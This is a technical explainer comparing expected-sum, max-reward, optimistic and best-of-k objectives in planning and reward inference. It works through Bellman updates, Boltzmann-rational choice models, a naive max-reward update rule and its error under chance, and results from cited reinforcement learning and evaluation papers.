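# Optimistic and Expected-Value Objectives in Planning and Reward Inference

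## Background: rewards, value updates and reward inference

Planning, in artificial intelligence and economics, means choosing actions whose consequences unfold over time and depend partly on chance. Most planning methods give each step a reward, a number that expresses how good the step is for the agent, and look for the actions with the highest average total reward. This standard aim is called the expected-sum objective. In the reverse problem, called reward inference or inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches someone act and estimates which rewards the person is pursuing. The observer usually assumes that the person is also maximising the expected sum.

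Some agents use a maximum, or something close to one, where the standard calculation uses a sum or an average. Someone may judge a holiday by its best day, or plan as if a gamble were more likely to succeed than it is. A programmer may run a language model twenty times on the same problem and keep only the best answer, in which case the quality of the average answer hardly matters.

### Markov decision processes

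A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual formal description of a planning problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

A small example comes from artint.info's *12.5 Decision Processes*, a section of the online textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth. Sam decides each weekend whether to relax or go to a party, and is either healthy or sick. Sam estimates the rewards and the odds as follows:

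| Sam is | Sam chooses to | Reward this weekend | Chance of being healthy next weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | relax | 7 | 0.95 |
| healthy | party | 10 | 0.7 |
| sick | relax | 0 | 0.5 |
| sick | party | 2 | 0.1 |

Partying is more fun than relaxing in both states, but it makes Sam more likely to be sick next weekend, and sick weekends are worth much less. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Sam has four possible policies, such as "party when healthy, relax when sick".

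Since the weekends go on indefinitely, Sam's rewards add up to infinity under every policy, so their total cannot be used to rank policies. Discounting solves this by multiplying next weekend's reward by γ, the following one by γ², and so on. The total becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … With γ = 0.8, a party worth 10 counts for 8 if it is a week away and 6.4 if it is two weeks away. No stream of rewards can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ) = 5 times the largest single reward. One can interpret γ as the effect of an interest rate, or as the chance that the process continues for another round.

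Adding up discounted rewards assumes something about what the agent wants. The website artint.info lists conditions that imply this assumption and describes them as quite strong. One is additive independence, which requires that the agent's preference between two options for the first two rewards not depend on later rewards. Someone who cares only about their best weekend violates this condition. Given a choice between weekends worth 9 then 0 and weekends worth 5 then 5, they prefer the first option if every later weekend is worth less than 9, but are indifferent if a later one is worth 10.

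### The standard Bellman update

The value V(s) of a state is the expected discounted total that an agent collects from there if it acts as well as possible. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman update, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, finds these values by repeated correction. One starts from any guess, say zero everywhere, and recomputes each state's value from the immediate reward and the current guesses for the states that may follow:

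Vᵢ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′) ]

In the first round all future values are zero, so only the coming weekend counts. Partying wins in both states, and the values become 10 for healthy and 2 for sick. The second round puts those two numbers in the place of the future:

| State and action | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| healthy, relax | 7 + 0.8 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2) | 14.68 |
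| healthy, party | 10 + 0.8 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) | 16.08 |
| sick, relax | 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) | 4.80 |
| sick, party | 2 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2) | 4.24 |

The new values are 16.08 and 4.8. The better action for a sick Sam is now to relax, whereas one round earlier it was to party. Relaxing gives up 2 points of fun but makes a healthy weekend afterwards much more likely. Further rounds change the values but not the policy, and after a thousand of them the values are 35.71 and 23.81. The values converge because each round multiplies the distance between any two sets of guesses by at most γ, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of reward inference in economics and machine learning. For Sam, this guarantees that an initial error of 35.71 falls below 0.42 within twenty rounds. The same reduction takes far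 longer when γ is close to 1.

The line for a healthy Sam at a party shows the operations in the update. The bracket averages over chance to give the expected value of next weekend's state, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. The update then sums over time by adding the discounted 7.6 to the 10 points Sam enjoys now, which gives 16.08. Finally, it takes the maximum over actions, keeping 16.08 because it is larger than the 14.68 for relaxing.

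Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, altered these operations one at a time to simulate people with different biases, and alternatives to the expected-sum objective can be classified in the same way. The max-reward objective replaces the sum over time with the single highest reward along a path. Optimism bias gives good outcomes extra weight in the average over chance, with ω setting the strength of the bias. The max@k objective counts only the best of k independent attempts. Ordinary expected-sum planning also takes a maximum over actions, so a "max" in a planner's code is not evidence that the agent aims for peak rewards.

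Reinforcement learning researchers also use "optimism" for exploration bonuses, extra reward that an algorithm credits to actions it has rarely or never tried. These bonuses lead the algorithm to gather information, and they are not the subject here.

### Running a model of choice backwards

Planning turns rewards into choices, and reward inference goes from the choices back to the rewards. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a model with 360 million parameters learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and recommendations from it improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The backward step is an application of Bayes' rule:

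P(r | D) = P(D | r) × P(r) / P(D)

Here r is a candidate reward function and D is the recorded choices. The prior P(r) is the observer's belief in r before seeing the choices, P(D | r) is the probability that a person with rewards r would make these choices, and the posterior P(r | D) is the observer's belief in r after seeing them. Dividing by P(D) only makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

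Everything specific to people sits in P(D | r). If the observer took people to be perfect planners, a single slip would push the probability of their true rewards to zero. Most methods therefore use the Boltzmann-rational model, under which better actions are more likely and no action is impossible. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use its standard form for MDPs:

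P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The Q-values follow from r. At β = 0 every action is equally likely whatever its value, and as β grows the person chooses the best action more often, which is why β is called the "rationality level". The probabilities depend only on differences in value between actions. In the long run a sick Sam loses 1.81 points by partying (22.00 against 23.81), so at β = 1 Sam relaxes 86% of the time, and at β = 0.1 only 55%. A healthy Sam loses about 0.6 points by relaxing, and at β = 1 parties 65% of the time. Mistakes that lose more points are rarer, which seems a sensible assumption about people.

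Suppose an observer does not know Sam's rewards and considers two possibilities, the table above and the same table with a party while sick worth 5 instead of 2. Under the second table, partying is the best plan even when Sam is sick (28.85 against 26.92). Sam falls ill and stays at home. At β = 1 that choice has probability 0.86 under the first table and 0.13 under the second, so an observer who began at even odds is now 87% confident in the first. A second such weekend raises this to 98%. If the observer had assumed β = 0.1, the first weekend would have raised the estimate only to 55%, because a person that erratic might have stayed at home for no reason. A party while healthy would have been weak evidence even at β = 1, where it has probability 0.65 under one table and 0.75 under the other.

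Different justifications of the formula give β different meanings. Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it by assuming a person who settles for something within a margin of the best and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible; a wider margin means a lower β. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, people choose perfectly but respond to passing tastes that the observer cannot see. If those tastes follow the extreme value distribution, the choices look Boltzmann-rational, and 1/β is the scale of the hidden tastes. A low β may then reflect the observer's ignorance more than any failing in the person. The model also does not describe limited brainpower, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out.

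The same formula, with two options, is used to train language models on human comparisons. The probability that a rater prefers answer x to answer y is 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(x) − r(y)])). In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe that developers typically fix one β for all raters and all questions. Fixing β this way treats any departure from the rewards as random noise, even where a shared bias pushes many raters in the same direction.

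Even with a correct model of choice and unlimited data, some ambiguity about the rewards remains. For example, adding 1 to all of Sam's rewards leaves Sam's choices the same. Rawat and Rust describe a much larger family of changes that preserve behaviour. Each change assigns an arbitrary number h(s) to every state, then adds γ times the expected h of the next state to each reward and subtracts the h of the present state. Records of behaviour cannot distinguish between the resulting rewards, but these rewards can make different actions optimal once the transition probabilities change. Bajgar and colleagues give two reasons to keep a distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate: this ambiguity and the limited number of demonstrations. A machine with a distribution can act cautiously where its uncertainty is large, or ask for demonstrations there.

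### The expected-sum assumption

The Q-values in the Boltzmann formula come from the standard Bellman update, so the model allows only for random errors in choosing. The person it describes still averages over the true odds and adds up rewards over time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most work in the field assumes exponential discounting and risk neutrality, although behavioural research finds that people often depart from both. This mismatch matters if the aim is to find out what the person wants. If the aim is only to imitate them, Skalse and Abate argue, a wrong reward function that produces the right behaviour is good enough.

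In Sam's case, the error arises if the first table is correct and Sam cares about the discounted sum but plans only for the coming weekend. When sick, Sam then goes to the party, because it earns 2 points that weekend rather than 0. An observer who assumes β = 1 and γ = 0.8 thinks Sam is planning far ahead, and raises the probability of the wrong table from 50% to 86%. After three such weekends the probability is above 99%, so more data strengthens the mistake. A scheduling assistant that acts on this estimate will book parties when Sam is sick. A sick Sam can then expect a discounted total of 16.15, compared with 23.81 under the best policy.

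An assistant that copied Sam would have done equally badly here. But Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) explain in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that rewards are usually inferred in order to optimise them in new settings where there is no behaviour to copy. Some settings amplify small errors in the reward into large errors in action. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case, in which a robot is so wrong about the options a person had that it takes the person's feedback to be the worst possible and updates towards the opposite of the true reward.

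Researchers disagree about whether small errors in the model of a person lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues proved that, with continuous actions, it is always possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose inferred reward is far off. Their construction is contrived, since it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. They also proved that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, provided that the data determine a unique reward function and that choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward.

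With unlimited data, a wrong β in the Boltzmann-rational model only scales all the inferred values by a common factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that this is the only error the model is robust to, where robustness means preserving that ranking. Assuming that a person adds up rewards when they actually care about peaks is a different kind of error, and tuning β is not guaranteed to correct it.

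## Which maximum is meant, and how each changes what an agent chooses

An agent that "goes for the best result" could be taking a maximum over time (as in the max-reward objective), over attempts (as in max@k), or over chance. The maximum over chance is the total from a perfectly lucky run. Someone with optimism bias treats that total as certain when ω is very large.

An agent can have one of these habits without the others. Chan and colleagues simulate a peak-seeking person who believes the true odds and an optimist who adds up rewards in the usual way.

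### Three options under four objectives

Suppose an agent chooses between three options that each last three steps, with no discounting. *Steady* gives a reward of 4 at every step. *Spike* gives 9 at the first step and nothing afterwards. *Gamble* gives nothing for two steps, then 20 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing.

| Option | Rewards | Expected sum | Expected highest reward | Best possible total | Expected best total of 5 attempts |
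|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steady | 4, 4, 4 | **12** | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| spike | 9, 0, 0 | 9 | **9** | 9 | 9 |
| gamble | 0, 0, then 20 or 0 | 4 | 4 | **20** | **13.45** |

An agent that maximizes the expected sum of rewards chooses steady. An agent that maximizes the expected highest single reward chooses spike, because steady never gives more than 4 at once and gamble's average is 0.2 × 20 = 4. An agent that maximizes the highest possible total chooses gamble.

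The last column depends on k. All k attempts at gamble fail with probability 0.8^k, so the expected best total is 20(1 − 0.8^k). This is 4 for one attempt, 7.2 for two, 9.76 for three, 11.81 for four and 13.45 for five. Repeating steady or spike does not raise the best total, because each gives the same total every time. Gamble therefore overtakes spike at three attempts and steady at five.

An extreme optimist and a person with five attempts both choose gamble. The optimist has one try and expects 20, but gets 4 on average. The person with five attempts gets 13.45 on average, so gamble is the right choice given the true odds. A less extreme optimist with one try also prefers gamble to steady if they put the chance of winning above 60%, since 0.6 × 20 = 12.

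Choosing spike is ambiguous in another way. Someone who cares about the highest reward would choose it, but so would someone who looks only one step ahead and compares 9 with 4. An observer could distinguish the two by moving the 9 to the last step. The first person would still choose spike because its highest reward is still 9, but the second would see no reward at spike's first step and switch to steady.

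A designer can also combine two of the maxima by scoring each attempt on its highest single reward and then keeping the best of k attempts. Steady scores 4 and spike scores 9, so the agent chooses gamble when k is at least 3. "We optimise for the best result" is therefore incomplete unless the designer also specifies what the maximum is taken over and how each attempt is scored.

### Duration, costs and spread

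Under the max-reward objective, how long a good thing lasts makes no difference. Rewards of 9, 9, 9 and 9, 0, 0 both score 9, although their sums are 27 and 9. Chan and colleagues justify modeling a person as peak-seeking by citing duration neglect, people's tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and ignore its length.

The same indifference gives an artificial agent no reason to stay in a good place. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, point out that this can help an agent search. An agent trained on the sum may settle in a corner of a maze that gives a small reward at every step. A max-reward agent that has already collected that reward loses nothing by leaving. Its best next action depends on its running maximum. If it has already collected a 9, steady adds nothing, while gamble adds 0.2 × (20 − 9) = 2.2 on average.

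An agent that maximizes its largest single reward also ignores penalties along the way. In *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning*, Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a grid of 3 rows and 12 columns containing gold mines. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has 11 moves. The bottom row has mines worth 2.1 to 2.9, then one worth 6 at the end. The top row has poorer mines at first but leads to one worth 9. Every square in the middle row except the first carries a penalty of 8.

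In all ten runs, the expected-sum agent learned to follow the bottom row, for a total reward of 27.5 and a highest single reward of 6, while the max-reward agent learned to follow the top row, for a total of 26.8 and a highest single reward of 9. The totals are close because an agent can move up through the first column with only a small penalty. Early in training, though, the max-reward agent earned much less total reward, which Gottipati and colleagues attribute to its readiness to cross the heavily penalized middle row from below. The max-reward objective does not discourage this crossing, whatever the size of the penalty, because a path with rewards of −8 and later 9 has the same highest reward as a path with only the 9.

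Finally, taking a maximum favors options whose rewards vary more. Suppose the alternative to steady is three steps that each pay 8 or 0 on a fair coin toss. Both options have an expected sum of 12, so an agent that maximizes the expected sum is indifferent between them. The highest reward from the coin option is 8 unless all three tosses pay 0, so its expected value is 8 × 7/8 = 7, compared with 4 for steady. A max-reward agent therefore values the coin option 3 points higher.

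Taking the best of many attempts has the same effect, and it can favour an option with a much lower average. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2014) studies an agent that samples repeatedly from several sources and keeps only the highest value it finds. The paper assumes that the chance of a value above x falls roughly as C/x^a when x is large. A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail, with more frequent extreme values. The expected highest of k draws is then about (Ck)^(1/a) × Γ(1 − 1/a), where Γ is the gamma function. This grows faster with k when the tail is heavier, because the exponent 1/a is larger.

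For example, suppose two sources follow the power law exactly, one with a = 4 and an average of 4, the other with a = 2 and an average of 2. For a single draw, the first source's expected value is twice as high. From 19 draws on, the second has the higher expected maximum, and at 100 draws the expected maxima are 11.6 for the first and 17.7 for the second. Carpentier and Valko note that heavy-tailed sources often have small averages, so an algorithm that looks for the highest average performs poorly at finding extremes.

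### When the objectives agree

If a path contains a single positive reward and zeros elsewhere, its sum equals its highest reward. This is why gamble scores 4 in both of the first two columns. If chance plays no part, every attempt gives the same total, so the expected sum, the best possible total and the best of k are equal, as they are for steady and spike.

A task with a single reward at the end and no randomness, such as finding the exit of a fixed maze for one point, satisfies both conditions, so all four objectives rank its options identically. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks the sum and the maximum by the same factor. Randomness in the agent does change it. For example, a language model answering a maths question receives one reward at the end, but it samples its answers at random, so the best of twenty can be far better than the average.

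Some tasks with intermediate rewards also have the same best policy under a sum and a maximum. Veviurko and colleagues use a row of five states in which the agent can move left, move right or stay. Each step that ends in the last state pays 1, each step that ends in the middle state pays x, which is between 0 and 1, and all other steps pay nothing. From the middle state, the choice is between staying there and moving on to the end:

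| From the middle state | Discounted sum | Discounted maximum |
|---|---|---|
| stay for ever | x/(1 − γ) | x |
| move to the end and stay | γ/(1 − γ) | γ |

Under either objective, the agent should move on exactly when x is below γ. But when Veviurko and colleagues randomly skipped most of the training updates for steps into the last state, the max-reward agent learned this policy significantly faster than the expected-sum agent. They attribute this to its more stable learning target, since its value for reaching the last state is the reward of 1, while the expected-sum agent has to keep revising its estimate of a long total.

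A designer can write a maximum as a sum. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (2026) describes a system that chooses where to take measurements and earns a reward only when a measurement beats the previous record, in proportion to the improvement. Starting from a record of 0, measurements of 3, 7, 5 and 9 earn 3, 4, 0 and 2. In general, these rewards add up to the final record minus the initial one, here 9, so maximising their undiscounted sum means maximising the best measurement. *HarnessTTT* (2026) describes an AI system for scientific discovery that is likewise trained on improvements in the best valid solution. Someone checking such a system would find an ordinary sum in the code, and would have to look at the reward function to discover that the agent is maximising its best result.

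### The same rewards with different objectives

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the objective matters by keeping the rewards of several simulated tasks fixed and changing only how the agent combines them over time. It compares the discounted sum with the discounted maximum, the minimum and a few others.

The simplest task is a grid of 3 by 4 squares. Each step carries a small penalty that varies from square to square, and reaching the goal earns a positive reward. The agent that maximised the discounted maximum reward ignored the penalties, because only the goal's positive reward determines the maximum. It also took a shorter path, because discounting makes that reward worth more the sooner the agent arrives. Without discounting, every path to the goal would have scored the same. The agent that maximised its minimum reward avoided the squares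 with the largest penalties. Three runs with different random seeds produced the same solutions.

In a second task, the agent crosses a windy plane towards a fixed goal and earns more near the centre. The max agent favoured high-reward routes, and the min agent behaved more cautiously and consistently. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the training method effectively maximised the highest *expected* reward along the path, so this result is weaker evidence about the max-reward objective. The two quantities can differ widely. If a coin toss decides whether a reward of 10 comes at the first or the second step, the highest reward is always 10, but the expected reward at each step is 5.

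The clearest differences appeared in Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which the agent controls a spacecraft's engines. The agent earns reward for approaching the landing pad, staying upright and landing softly, and loses reward for burning fuel, hitting the ground hard and drifting away. The agent trained on the discounted sum descended smoothly and used little fuel, while the one trained on the discounted maximum used aggressive thrust and flew erratically. It sometimes failed to slow down, which made hard landings and mission failure more likely.

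One reason is that penalties don't affect a maximum once any step has a positive reward, so the fuel and impact penalties no longer restrain the agent. Discounting may be another. At the γ of 0.99 used here, a landing bonus of 100 that is 300 steps away is worth about 5. An expected-sum agent adds those 5 points to whatever else it earns, but a max-reward agent gains nothing from them if some nearer reward is worth 6.

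An agent trained on the sum plus the maximum landed much like the agent trained on the sum alone, but slightly more aggressively. An agent trained on the sum minus the variance of its rewards stayed in the air until the mission ended, apparently because successful and failed landings both produce extreme rewards.

Tang and colleagues saw similar recklessness in two simulated walking robots, which were rewarded at every step for staying upright and moving forward and penalized for effort. When trained on the maximum, a one-legged robot moved so aggressively that it lost its balance, and a four-legged one ran too fast and rolled over. A fall ends the episode, so an expected-sum agent loses all the rewards it would have earned later, while a max-reward agent that has already had its best step loses nothing. When trained on the minimum, the one-legged robot avoided the effort penalty by not using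 its joints at all, and also fell over.

The lander and robot results are averages over four random seeds, and the descriptions of behaviour rest partly on sample trajectories. The results also have limited bearing on max-reward agents in general, because these reward functions were designed to be summed and include penalties that only work in a sum. Where the reward simply rises as the agent gets closer to its goal, the maximum can be the better choice. Veviurko and colleagues used such a reward to train a robot arm to move a puck to a target, and the max-reward version of the learning algorithm succeeded on two tasks where the standard version failed completely. Replacing a sum with a maximum therefore calls for re-examining the rewards, especially any penalty that represents a safety limit.

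### Which tasks suit which objective

Whether a maximum describes the task depends mainly on what happens to the results. It does if someone keeps the best one and throws the rest away, but not if every result takes effect, including the low ones.

Drug design is an example of the first kind. Gottipati and colleagues' agent builds molecules through a sequence of chemical reactions, and a chemist can take the best molecule even if it appears halfway through. Gottipati and colleagues suggest the same objective for finding the formula that best fits a dataset, or the best site for storing carbon dioxide underground. In their experiments, switching an existing method from the sum to the maximum modestly raised the best predicted activity against three HIV targets, from 7.89 to 7.97, from 7.55 to 7.67 and from 9.05 to 9.20. On a measure of drug-likeness, both versions reached 0.948, the same score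 as the best molecule in the starting collection. Performance was sensitive to γ, whose best value differed between targets.

A maximum over attempts suits the search for mathematical constructions and fast computer programs. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a language model on a single open problem and keep only its best solution. They discard the model, so its average performance doesn't matter as long as it beats the record once. They argue that training on expected reward works against this goal, because the model can settle on safe answers with good scores and stop trying risky ones. A breakthrough also adds little to the average. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, one that takes 1,900 earns almost the same reward. With 25,600 attempts per problem, at a cost of around $500, their method produced a program for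 one graphics chip that runs in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. The method also builds new attempts on earlier solutions, so the result is not due to the objective alone.

Max@k makes sense only if someone can recognise the best attempt, since picking one of the k at random gives only the average. A timer or a proof checker can identify the best attempt reliably, but a reader choosing between twenty plausible essays may not. The penalty for each attempt must also be small. If each attempt in the earlier example loses 1 point, gamble nets at most 8.8, with seven attempts, while one attempt at steady nets 11.

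A deployed service rarely meets these conditions. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding part of an order, and had each model attempt every task 20 times. An attempt passed only if it left the company's records in the right state, with no unrelated changes. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once, which is its pass@20, but only 10.93% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5, which did best on single attempts, solved 47.53% all 20 times. A company that chose Qwen3.8-27B for its high pass@20 would get a far less dependable service than if it had chosen Claude Opus 5.

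Retrying does not solve this problem. The benchmark restores the records before each attempt, but a company that has refunded the wrong customer cannot start again from a clean copy. Li and colleagues also found that many failed attempts ended normally after making valid changes to the records, so the conversation may not show that a retry is needed.

The average success rate is also an incomplete guide. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of single attempts and solved 47.53% of tasks 20 times in a row. If its chance of success had been 66.50% on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. It therefore handles nearly half of the tasks dependably, and its failures are concentrated in the others, which is useful to know when deciding what to delegate to it.

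*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pass@k, which requires at least one success in k attempts, for code generation and brainstorming, where a person can choose among the outputs. For agents that work without supervision, it recommends requiring success on all k attempts. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 34.3% chance of succeeding in all three. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that coding agents' scores drop by a factor of two to three when every attempt must succeed instead of at least one.

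Expected sums remain a good default for tasks in which progress accumulates. Tang and colleagues add the conditions that the timing of rewards should matter little and that each step should provide reliable feedback. They also warn that in safety-critical tasks, many good steps can outweigh a few dangerous ones in the sum. A maximum would be worse because it ignores bad steps. For safety-critical tasks, the designer needs a separate limit on the worst outcomes or an objective that includes the minimum.

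## Writing the highest reward along a path into a value update

One can calculate the highest reward along a path backwards from its end, one step at a time, just as one can the sum. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, then

max(r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃, …) = max(r₁, γ × max(r₂, γr₃, …))

so the score of a path is the larger of its first reward and γ times the score of the rest. Take rewards of 3, 7 and 5 with γ = 0.9. The last step scores 5, the last two score max(7, 0.9 × 5) = 7, and the whole path scores max(3, 0.9 × 7) = 6.3. This suggests a simple change to the standard Bellman update, with a maximum in place of the plus sign:

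V(s) = maxₐ E[ max(r, γV(s′)) ]

Here E averages over the rewards and next states that can follow action a. This formula, called the naive rule below, gives the right values if nothing is random. Otherwise, it can give values that are too low, and the error can change which action looks best.

### Origins and first uses of the naive rule

Quah and Quek made the first attempt at a learning rule for the max-reward objective in 2006. They mistakenly swapped an average and a maximum. Tang and colleagues explain that, as a result, the method in effect optimised the highest expected reward along the path. Gottipati and colleagues corrected the mistake in 2020 and arrived at the naive rule.

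Adopting it takes about one line of code. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learns Q-values by moving each one a little towards a target after every step. The usual target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), but Gottipati and colleagues use max(r, γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)).

They made the same change in an existing system for designing drug molecules. Each run starts from one of roughly 150,000 available chemicals. At every step the agent picks a type of reaction and a second ingredient, and a simulator works out the product and its reward. The change slightly improved the single best molecule for each HIV target and raised most of the averages over the best 100 molecules. Average predicted activity rose from 7.16 to 7.51 against one target and from 8.96 to 9.06 against another. Against the third it stayed at 7.81, or rose from 7.63 to 7.75 among molecules for which the activity predictor is considered reliable.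 Nobody synthesised the molecules for the comparison. The simulator computes each product by a fixed procedure, so the naive rule's weakness when outcomes are random probably mattered little here.

Gottipati and colleagues also proved that repeated updates converge. Taking the maximum with r never moves two numbers further apart, since max(r, x) and max(r, y) differ by at most |x − y|. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two sets of guesses by at most γ, as in the standard case. This proves that the updates settle on one set of values, but not that these values are the expected highest rewards. The derivation leaves that unproved because it starts from the average of the highest reward, then replaces everything after the next step by its average before comparing it with r.

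Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, note that neither of these max-reward methods guarantees the best policy when transitions are random. They generalise the idea by replacing the sum in the Bellman update with other operations, and give conditions under which the updates still find the best policy. Their experiments use the minimum, which suits communication networks because the slowest link on a route limits its speed. In one wireless network task, their update learned noticeably faster and more stably than an earlier method that estimated values from complete runs. Robot safety researchers separately developed similar rules to keep the worst constraint violation low. Veviurko and colleagues report that these rules also apply only in deterministic settings.

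### The error under chance

Let G be the highest reward that will still come after the present step. The max-reward objective needs the average of max(r, G). The naive rule has stored only the average of G, so it calculates max(r, E[G]). The two differ because max(r, G) cuts off bad outcomes at r but counts good outcomes in full. Averaging first lets the bad outcomes cancel the good ones. Jensen's inequality is the general statement:

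E[max(r, G)] ≥ max(r, E[G])

Applying it at every step shows that, for any fixed policy, the naive value is at most the expected highest reward. The two are equal if the environment and the policy are both deterministic.

Veviurko and colleagues give an example in which the error changes the decision. An agent first receives a reward of 6 whatever it does. It then chooses between a wide bet, which yields 12 or 0, and a narrow bet, which yields 9 or 7. The two outcomes of each bet are equally likely, and there is no discounting.

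| Second step | Highest reward on the path | True expected highest reward | Average of the bet alone | Naive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wide bet | 12 or 6 | **9** | 6 | max(6, 6) = 6 |
| narrow bet | 9 or 7 | 8 | 8 | max(6, 8) = **8** |

The wide bet is better, because the agent keeps the 6 it already has even if the bet pays 0. An agent that follows the naive rule takes the narrow bet, because under that rule it must either stop with the 6 or give it up to bet.

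The naive value of the narrow bet is correct because 9 and 7 are both above 6, so nothing needs cutting off. The error affects only the wide bet and can therefore reverse the ranking, whereas an error of the same size for every option would leave the ranking unchanged.

The naive rule can give the correct value even when rewards are random. In the earlier example of three coin tosses that each pay 8 or 0, it gives 4 for the last toss, (8 + 4)/2 = 6 for the last two and (8 + 6)/2 = 7 for all three, which is the true expected maximum. An error arises only if a reward lies between possible values of the highest later reward, as 6 lies between 0 and 12. Tasks with many intermediate rewards and uncertain later ones are the most prone to this error.

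It also matters where the code takes the average. Suppose the reward of 6 leads at even odds to a state with a guaranteed reward of 12 or to one with a guaranteed reward of 0. The naive rule compares 6 with each next state's value separately and correctly obtains (12 + 6)/2 = 9. The convergence proof by Gottipati and colleagues covers a variant that averages the next states' values before taking the maximum, which gives max(6, 6) = 6. Their Q-learning target uses one observed next state at a time, so it corresponds to the naive rule. Someone checking an implementation can run both examples, since the naive rule gets only the bets wrong and the variant gets both wrong.

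### Adding the running maximum to the state

After the first step, the right choice depends on y, the highest reward the agent has collected so far. For y between 0 and 12, the wide bet gives an expected highest reward of (12 + y)/2. The narrow bet gives 8 as long as y is at most 7.

| Running maximum y | Wide bet | Narrow bet | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | narrow |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | narrow |
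| 4 | 8 | 8 | either |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | wide |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | wide |

Suppose now that the first reward is 0 or 6 with equal probability, and that the agent reaches the same state in both cases. The best policy takes the narrow bet after a 0 and the wide bet after a 6, for an expected highest reward of (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. Always taking the narrow bet gives 8, and always taking the wide bet gives 7.5. Choosing at random between them gives something in between, so no policy that considers only the current state can exceed 8.

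Changing the rewards cannot solve this as long as they depend only on the original states and actions. In an ordinary expected-sum problem, each bet would then have the same value after a 0 as after a 6, so any reward function that made the narrow bet better after a 0 would also make it better after a 6. At best, the designer could make the two bets equally good, which would give the agent no reason to choose correctly.

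Veviurko and colleagues solve the problem by adding the running maximum to the state. Their Q-value q(s, a, y) is the expected value of the larger of y and the highest discounted reward still to come, and their update is

q(s, a, y) ← γ E[ max(y′, maxₐ′ q(s′, a′, y′)) ], with y′ = max(r, y)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps old and new rewards on the same scale. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 6 becomes a running maximum of 6.67 one step later, because a reward at that step must exceed 6.67 to be worth more than 6 at the start. The wide bet therefore averages (12 + 6.67)/2 = 9.33 at the second step, which the γ in front of the formula converts to 8.4 at the first. The narrow bet comes to 7.2. Listing the paths gives the same numbers. For the wide bet, max(6, 10.8) and max(6, 0) average 8.4.

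The first y′ inside the maximum is necessary even though q can never be below the running maximum, because without it a table of zeros would also satisfy the equation. Veviurko and colleagues build the same constraint into their neural networks by forcing the output to be at least y.

They prove that each round of this update multiplies the distance between two sets of guesses by at most γ. The update therefore has a single solution, which, unlike the naive rule's, is the true expected highest reward. Their proof for the optimal case is similar to the one for a fixed policy. They also derive policy gradients, formulas for improving a neural network that chooses actions directly, so the method works with most modern learning algorithms.

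The method requires non-negative rewards because its running maximum starts at 0. If every reward is negative, the maximum stays at 0 and all policies look equally good. Veviurko and colleagues note that any bounded reward function can be made non-negative, for instance by adding a constant. But with discounting, adding a constant can change which policy a max-reward agent prefers. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 in five steps' time is worth 1.18, which is more than a reward of 1 now. After adding 10 to both, the later reward is worth 7.09 and the immediate one 11. In an infinite discounted sum, the constant would add the same amount to every policy's return and leave the ranking unchanged. A designer who shifts the rewards for a max-reward agent should therefore keep γ close to 1 or check that the shift preserves the intended ranking.

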